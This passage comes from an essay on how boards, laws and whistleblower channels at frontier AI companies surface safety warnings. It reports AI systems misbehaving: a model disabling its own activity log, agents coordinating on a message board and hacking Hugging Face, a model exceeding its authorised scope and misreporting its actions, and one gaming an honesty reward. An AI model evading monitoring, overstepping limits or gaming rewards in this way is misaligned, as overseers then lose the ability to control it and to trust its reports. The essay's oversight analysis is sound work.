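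OpenAI's leaders ordinarily decide whether to release a model, but the SSC can stop a release. In that sense, Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) is right to describe the committee as having final authority over releases. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever held up a model. If it never has, that may be because every model was safe enough, or because the committee never heard about the ones that weren't.

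Christiano joined the SSC and the Foundation's board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He keeps his government post but takes no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When he joined the board, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

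Christiano's appointment fills a gap that staff had noticed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2023, testified that she had worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked similar safety experience. Christiano can read a test log and knows what it should contain. But he is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board, and seeing what the other directors see won't help him much if management gives them all the same one-page summary.

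Much also depends on people who hold positions at both the Foundation and the business. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is chief executive of both. At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether, as head of the Foundation, he could fire himself as head of the business. Altman resisted the question, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

### Anthropic's board and its trustees

Anthropic splits oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original 2023 design, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the directors. The trustees also have powers over outside reviews and certain risky decisions, and the company must notify them of some major changes.

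Still, the trustees are one step further from the people who run the tests than the directors are. They might choose an excellent director and never learn what that director found, because directors have a duty to keep company information confidential. If the trustees have to approve a risky decision, they depend on whoever prepares their briefing papers.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since the share sale of November 2026. A company listed on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee of independent directors, who can hire their own advisers at the company's expense and must provide a confidential channel for staff complaints about accounting. Its independent directors must also meet regularly without executives, which would help a director who wanted to discuss a dangerous model without Amodei in the room. But no equivalent rule gives a safety committee its own advisers.

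The listing may also increase the pressure on the company to move faster. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees' current security depends on how large that majority must be and who holds the votes, so a director should check both in the company's charter.

Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it was important to report directly to a board. A fair question for him is which of Anthropic's safety researchers have that right today.

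### Ordinary boards at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta have ordinary corporate boards, with no separate foundation or trust above them. Founders hold most of the votes: Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies, so either could soon vote out a board that tried to dismiss him.

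Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no such protection, but a warning there has to pass through more people. It goes from a test team to Demis Hassabis, then to Pichai, and then to directors who also oversee a search engine, a video site and an advertising business under antitrust scrutiny. If such a board met eight times a year for five hours each time and spent a tenth of that time on AI safety, it would have four hours a year to cover every model and every danger. Regulators should ask which committee at each of these companies is responsible for AI safety, and how long it spent on the subject last year.

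### What the law requires directors to know

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges have developed a duty of oversight for directors. It began with a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its staff made illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Under the rule that Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted, directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore the reports they receive through it.

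Hardly any shareholder got far with such a claim in the two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had known about contamination at the plants for years. The board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court found that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

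In 2021, another Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the lawsuit, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors heard about safety only when management chose to raise it, and employees' safety complaints had no reliable way of reaching them.

The parallel with AI companies is close. A company that does little except build AI models can hardly call their safety a side issue, especially Anthropic, which warned of catastrophic risks in its prospectus. Alphabet could argue that AI safety is one concern among many, but that argument weakens as it puts AI into more of its products.

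Even so, a breach is very hard to prove. The shareholder must show bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness, and even a clumsy reporting system counts as an effort to meet the duty. A committee that meets and keeps minutes will usually satisfy the first part of the duty, even if management gives it bland summaries. To sue on the company's behalf, the shareholder normally also has to show that at least half the directors are too compromised to decide whether the company should sue. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect documents, largely to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders will struggle to find out about a dangerous result that a chief executive mentions only in informal conversation.

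The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true. Both cases then settled, for $60 million and $237.5 million, so no court decided whether those directors had breached their duty.

Delaware courts have also been much more willing to punish directors for ignoring lawbreaking than for misjudging a business risk. A board that never heard about a dangerous but legal model might therefore escape liability. New laws on frontier AI, such as California's, make this less likely because they add legal requirements that a company could break. The company must also have suffered a loss, so a near miss usually gives nobody a reason to sue. Any money recovered goes to the company, and people harmed by the model get none of it.

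Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's two organisations are Delaware corporations, and Meta has long been one. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so enforcing its directors' duties falls mainly to the attorney general. Trust law, not the duty of oversight, governs Anthropic's trustees. SpaceX moved to Texas in 2024. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3 percent, before suing to enforce directors' duties. At a company of SpaceX's size, a 3 percent stake would cost tens of billions of dollars.

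Well-run boards customarily follow stricter standards than the law requires. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a board could not accept it if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one, even if the model proved safe. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and based his answer on facts that Musk's lawyer told him to assume, but the principle he described is sound.

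### Questions a director should ask

Directors should first ask who may speak to the board without asking the chief executive. OpenAI executives evidently could approach directors in 2022, but they did not feel able to until late 2023. When people meet directors only in an emergency, they are afraid to ask for a meeting because the request looks like an accusation. The head of safety would do better to meet the SSC or its equivalent alone every quarter, whether or not anything is wrong. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to send their findings to directors and management at the same time.

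Directors also need to see some original results. They can't read everything, and they would miss more by trying than by reading good summaries. But they could pick two or three findings each quarter and ask for the original logs, the testers' own account and the version the chief executive received. In the earlier invented case, they would see "switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs" next to "no blocking issues". They should choose the findings themselves, from a full list of tests, because management would naturally pick ones it had handled well.

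If the chief executive draws up the board's agenda, safety may come last, after the budget discussion has run over time. A director can read the past year's agendas and note who proposed each safety item, how long the board spent on it, and whether any item was dropped from a draft.

The board could also have its own technical staff. If the SSC had five members who each gave it two days a month, they would have 120 working days a year between them to cover every model and safeguard at OpenAI. Two full-time analysts would add more than 400. The analysts should report to the committee's chair, who would also decide their pay, because an analyst on loan from a research team might be reluctant to criticize a team they will have to return to.

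OpenAI's former directors had lawyers but did not use them to check Sutskever's memo before acting on it. They feared that questions would alert Altman, so they decided to remove him on largely secondhand evidence, then could not defend the decision to the staff. A board should choose an outside investigator in advance and have that person carry out small routine inquiries every year. Employees would then be used to the investigator's questions, so an interview about the chief executive would attract much less attention.

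### A director elected by employees

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that staff at AI companies should press for an elected representative on the board or for a works council, a formal body that advises executives on behalf of employees. It argues that researchers are closest to the technology, may spot flaws before leaders do, and are so hard to replace that companies have to listen to them. It acknowledges the worry that sharing power in this way would slow a company down, but argues that firms that do it well can become more competitive.

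An elected director at OpenAI in 2023 could have told the other directors earlier about the complaints against Altman, and warned them that staff would revolt if they dismissed him without an explanation.

More than 95 percent of employees asked for Altman's return, so a director they had elected would very probably have sided with him. Staff at AI companies own shares and lose money when a release is delayed. Safety staff are also a small minority. If 200 of a company's 4,000 employees work on safety, they have 5 percent of the votes, and a candidate who promised higher pay and more computing power could easily win.

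In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Volkswagen had such a board while its engineers were rigging diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, but outside researchers and American regulators were the ones who exposed the fraud. An elected director hears only what colleagues are willing to say, and people who are hiding something from management will probably hide it from the director too.

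Electing an employee to the board also raises legal difficulties. The employee would owe loyalty to the company, not to the people who elected them, and would have to keep secrets from those people. They would also go back to work for the executives after each meeting.

A narrower version would avoid some of these problems. Safety staff alone could elect one of their own as a non-voting observer on the safety committee for two years, with the right to see its papers and add a written comment. The company would have to guarantee the observer's job for some time afterwards. An observer who knew about the log finding could point out that it was missing from the papers, which an outside director could not do without first hearing about it.

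## Ways for staff to go past their managers

When a tester's finding stalls with a manager, the tester can use an anonymous internal channel, go directly to the board, report to a regulator, talk to the press, or resign. Each step reaches people the company has less control over, and is generally harder on the employee. The employee can also safely take less evidence at each step, which is why warnings that reach the public often come with little proof.

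### What each route can carry

Suppose a tester sees a model switch off its activity log in four of fifty runs, then learns that the chief executive has read only the words "no blocking issues".

Staff can share everything through an internal channel, including the raw logs, because nothing leaves the company. But anonymity protects them less when few people could have written the report. If three people ran a test, a manager who sees the report has a one in three chance of guessing who wrote it. The first reader may also be a lawyer or compliance officer who doesn't understand why a missing log matters.

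Directors can see secret material too, and they can overrule the chief executive. But an employee who takes a concern to a director usually has to give their own name, and the director will probably start by asking management about the concern.

A regulator can force a company to hand over records. California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A subpoena works best when its drafters know which records exist,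 and employees can tell them.

Journalists can publish within days, and they can take an interest even if no one has broken the law. But the tester can't safely give them the logs, so the story will probably rely on unnamed sources whose credibility readers can't judge.

Resigning is the best proof that an employee is sincere, and the announcement can reach a huge audience. Jacob Coxon's post announcing his departure from Anthropic had over 115 million views by the time Axios published *Scoop*. But employees who resign lose access to the company's new test results.

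### What California's law protects

The main American law written for AI staff is California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously, and must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

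Directors who receive a briefing only once a quarter may learn of a problem too late. One of OpenAI's teams noticed its agents using a message board about 46 days before the models began breaking into Hugging Face. If someone on that team had used the channel the same day, and directors received a briefing every 91 days, the chance of a briefing falling within those 46 days would have been 46/91, or about 51 percent. A company could also brief its directors in early January and again in late June, almost six months apart, and still have done so once in each quarter. A sensible company would telephone a director about anything urgent and keep the quarterly briefing as a backstop.

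#### Who is covered

The channel is for "covered employees", which the California Legislature defined as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds this definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have been covered.

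California's whistleblower protections for AI do not cover outside evaluators or contractors, whom companies often hire to attack models in tests. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Leaving outsiders unprotected matters more now that California is encouraging outside checks. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI.

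#### What counts as a reportable danger

A covered employee can disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger but doesn't have to prove it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

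- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The log finding only partly fits this definition. Evading control is on the list, but the tester would also need reasonable cause to connect a missing log with dozens of casualties. The law separately requires the company to report some deception by models to the state within 15 days as a "critical safety incident", but this excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Four runs in such a test would therefore not count, though the same behaviour in everyday internal use might, if it showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

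The tester may find it easier to report that the company broke its own safety framework. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published, and California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the authorities. If the company promised in its framework to investigate monitoring failures and didn't, the tester can report that without estimating how many people might die. An investigator should check how specific a company's framework is, because a vague one gives staff less to report.

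The Hugging Face breach triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. An employee would therefore have had little basis for accusing OpenAI of failing to report it. On August 21, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The legislature had little time to act on the request because its session ended ten days later.

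#### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to it. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the records. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues and must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

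The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI contrasts with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so only a lawsuit is likely to deter it.

The law lets employees use the internal channel based on a good-faith belief, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under that part of the law even though they used the channel properly.

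SB 53 has gaps, but it should help the many insiders who don't know whether their company has a reporting policy. A company must post a notice of covered employees' rights or write to each of them every year. Luskin (2025) counts such reminders among the law's useful features, despite the critical headline of *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

### New York, Congress and Europe

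New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law. Unlike SB 53, that law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to the public even if only one person might be hurt.

No federal law specifically protects AI staff who report risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, and it would prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors,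 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Neither version had become law when they wrote in August. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so an employee would need to check the final text before relying on these protections.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer who believes Anthropic misdescribed a safety incident to investors can therefore report it as a securities matter, regardless of how many deaths the incident could have caused.

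The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in setting out how to tell whether a reporting channel works. Its measure on risk culture suggests that, in a healthy culture, staff use the channels, and anonymous surveys find that they know about them and feel comfortable using them. Companies should also explain their whistleblower policy to staff every year and not retaliate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and a company can meet the measure in other ways, but a regulator can reasonably ask a signatory for its survey results.

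| Rules | Whom they protect | What those people can report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident; breaches of SB 53 |
| California's general labour law | All employees | Violations of law |
| New York's general labour law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to the public |
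| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to health, safety or national security |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and relatives who could suffer retaliation | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, since August 2026 |

LawAI points out that both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area. A company could therefore punish a whistleblower through a spouse's job, and SB 53 does not address this.

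### Company policies before and after "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, at a time when the law gave him little protection.

The "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo signed that June, asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked them to allow open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. The signers accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

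SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires an anonymous reporting channel. But reports made through that channel go only to the company, and the law does not protect employees who go to the press, even as a last resort.

Some AI companies have made their own promises to staff who raise concerns. OpenAI published a *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024 and lets any employee use it to report breaches of its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms into some agreements with departing staff, but a co-founder said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that future terms would not prevent anyone from raising such concerns. Under Microsoft's frontier framework, staff can use the company's existing reporting channels, anonymously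 if they wish. xAI's framework mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Policies like these show what a company permits, but how often staff use them would be better evidence of whether they trust the company. Some official figures should come in 2027, when California's Attorney General must start producing a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will not include reports that stay inside companies.

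### The price of leaving

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

In a hypothetical grant, an employee receives $2 million of shares over four years, and the first eighth vests after six months. An employee who leaves at four months gives up the $250,000 they would have received two months later, as well as the remaining $1.75 million. One who leaves a week after the first vesting date keeps the $250,000 and may be no less sincere. Departures in the weeks before a vesting date are therefore strong evidence of urgency, while those just afterwards show little either way.

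Kokotajlo faced a different kind of choice. Anyone who quits gives up shares they have not yet earned, but OpenAI also threatened to take away shares he already owned if he criticized the company. A director reviewing exit agreements should look for that condition first, since it discourages people from speaking even when they no longer have a job to lose.

Staff who raise objections may also have their reputations damaged. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. They present the case as part of a pattern of silencing, which goes further than the known facts. Whichever side is right, the executive now has to explain the accusation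 to future employers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company claims they mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking about safety or for working with outside researchers.

Each described being given a different reason. Korbak, METR's contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote that the reason OpenAI gave him was how he communicated with the nonprofit. "No other reasons were given and nothing was put in writing," he wrote, as NPR reported. Balesni said OpenAI accused him on his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak and colleagues add that Balesni had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and discussed the work with board members and top executives.

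Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. A research leader wrote in an internal memo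 that OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

#### What would decide it

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. An independent investigator would need four kinds of evidence:

1. The written rules on the day of each alleged violation, and any approval from a manager. The three say that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry. If so, the company will struggle to show that they broke an established one.
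2. The messages themselves. METR should have copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so OpenAI is not the only possible source. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.
3. The event that started the company's investigation. A routine security alert would support OpenAI's account, and an awkward email about safety the day before would support the employees'.
4. The treatment of other staff. If a salesperson shared similar material with a customer and received only a warning, the policy was probably not the whole reason.

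Wang's account is the easiest to check. Mail logs would show when she opened the message and when she reported it, and the help desk would have a record of her earlier request. OpenAI might also have had good grounds for dismissing one employee and poor grounds for dismissing another.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so Korbak might have no claim under that law even if OpenAI dismissed him purely for being too candid with METR, though complaints he made to his managers could still count. A court could therefore rule for OpenAI without settling whether its staff can speak freely to evaluators, which is the question colleagues care about most.

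#### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Colleagues cannot read the investigation file, but they know that two people who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and a third who worked on safety suddenly lost their jobs.

Suppose an employee is willing to raise a concern as long as the chance of losing their job over it is below 2 percent, and before October thought it was 1 percent. After the dismissals, the employee believes OpenAI's account is probably true but sees a 30 percent chance that the company was retaliating. If it was, the employee would put the risk of speaking up at 10 percent. The new estimate is

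0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

so the employee now keeps quiet while still thinking that the company is probably innocent.

Some safety staff will do things that deserve dismissal, so a company can't avoid this by never dismissing them. Privacy and possible lawsuits also limit what it can publish. But it can give the dismissed employee specific reasons in writing, and have a director or outside lawyer read the file and tell staff whether the evidence supports those reasons. It can also state the rule the person broke. Korbak and colleagues recommended something similar to this last step when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, so a director can now ask to see the rules.

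### How to test a channel

A director who asks about whistleblowing will often hear that the company has a hotline and nobody has used it. Zero reports could mean that nothing is wrong, that staff don't know about the hotline, or that they are afraid to use it.

A company where more staff see serious problems can also be more likely to receive no reports, as two invented companies show. At the first, one employee sees something serious in a year. Ninety percent of staff know about the reporting channel and 80 percent of those would use it, so the chance of a report is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance of none is 28 percent. At the second, 20 employees each see something serious in a year, but only 40 percent of staff know about the channel and only 5 percent of those would use it. Each of the 20 has a 2 percent chance of reporting, so the chance of no reports is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent,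 which is more than twice the chance at the first company.

The number of reports therefore means little until the board knows what share of staff could find the channel without help. The board can find this out with an anonymous survey, which it can also use to ask staff whether they saw something worth reporting and whether they reported it. It can then compare reports per hundred staff across departments. If 200 safety staff made six reports and 1,500 engineers made none, the engineers probably need more attention than the safety staff. A sudden rise in reports after a training session may be good news, because more people may now know where to go.

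The speed of a company's response is easier to judge. SB 53 requires an update at least once a month, and the EU's directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and explain what they did about it within three months. A finding about a model that employees use every day should get a first answer within a day or two. The board should ask for the slowest response times as well as the average, since the average can be five days even if one serious report went unanswered for three months.

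To find out what reaches the board, directors could arrange a drill. The chair and an outside evaluator write a realistic report about an invented fault, and a trusted employee submits it anonymously. They note when someone replies, whether the reply makes sense, and how the next board paper describes the report. If the report states that a model "switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs" and the board paper lists only "one low-priority technical query", reports are losing important details in this channel, just as they do when they pass through managers. The chair should end the drill before anyone stops real work because of it.

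Finally, the board should check what happened to employees who reported concerns under their own names. Suppose 12 employees did so and five of them left within a year, at a company where 10 percent of staff normally leave each year. Chance alone would produce five or more departures less than once in 200 cases. That would not prove retaliation, because people who report problems may already be unhappy and looking for other work. Someone independent should ask all five why they left, and compare the pay and promotions of the seven who stayed with those of colleagues in similar jobs.

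## Whether leaders act on what they know

Some of the employees who spoke to Mills in November feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Executives can only make that choice if they know about the risk, so these employees feared that executives would fail to act on a risk they knew about.

A decision is usually better evidence of what a leader believes than an interview is, because the leader has to give something up to make it. But leaders also delay models for other reasons, such as a lawsuit or a shortage of chips, and a leader who fully understands a danger may go ahead anyway. Suppose that leaders who take a warning seriously delay a release 60 percent of the time, and leaders who don't still delay 20 percent of the time. An investigator who starts out thinking the two kinds of leader are equally likely should be 75 percent confident after a delay that the leader took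 the warning seriously. If the release goes ahead on schedule, the investigator should still think there is a 33 percent chance that the leader took the warning seriously, so an on-time release is far from proof that the leader ignored it.

### Two models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its own tests had revealed a large increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan probably made the decision, if Anthropic's 2025 rule for such decisions still applied.

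Other customers waited about two months. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic lost some sales by waiting but gained publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. But the danger was real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws.

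Restricting a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little about what a model might do inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, as Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, explained the decision in public, but under OpenAI's framework it belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated.

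OpenAI had trained a model it could not sell, and the October launch did not happen. Its customers waited only until November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Of the decisions made in 2026, this one is probably the best evidence that a staff warning can change a release. The model's selling point was that it could do more complex work with less human help, and a model working alone is most dangerous if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. It had not yet hurt anyone outside OpenAI. Still, OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. California was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and a second incident would have been disastrous for the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A director could therefore ask whether employees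 kept using GPT-6.1 after September 28.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. If that hold began on July 20, when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, it lasted 39 days.

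OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did report that monitoring a model now takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it.

Altman explained that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But he didn't act on the earliest warnings. Months earlier, employees had told executives that monitoring was too weak, and in May one team had seen agents using a message board. Kahn's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists why the company didn't pause training then as an unanswered question. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders can stop work once they are convinced, but it is weaker evidence that their own staff can convince them.

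OpenAI's own rules may have required more than a pause. At the Critical level of danger, its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that several experts thought the models in the breach had reached that level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but added that the definition requires a model to develop exploits "of all severity levels", which the breach may not have demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this. It later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so it evidently decided that the models in the breach did not qualify. OpenAI's pause went further than it had promised if that decision was right, but fell short if it was wrong.

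On August 31, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and it had found three. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported another. Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused training on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. The company did not say who decided to pause or estimate what the pause cost.

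In mid-August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest *Risk Report*. Judging by the dates, some of its training was probably on hold at the time. That is consistent with the statement, because stopping the riskiest practice tasks is a much smaller step than stopping a model. But anyone who relied on the statement would have thought that Anthropic was doing less than it was.

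Anthropic's earlier decisions may be better evidence about its leaders, because no public incident forced them. In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, staff were producing practice tasks faster than the company could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide its real thinking. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

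That is a lot of work for a company to lose while competing with others. But the account is Anthropic's own, published when the company badly wanted to look careful. A chief executive who orders a freeze still depends on human reviewers to act on later warnings. Anthropic also admitted that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts about flawed tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in training too long.

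Both companies had other motives for pausing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Adler is right that outsiders can't easily rely on a pause that a company designs, times and ends by itself.

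### Promises the companies did not keep

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team responsible for this research. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. About half a dozen people told Fortune that month that the team never got close to the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the work across its research.

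Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, so they knew of his concerns but either did not share them or did not act on them.

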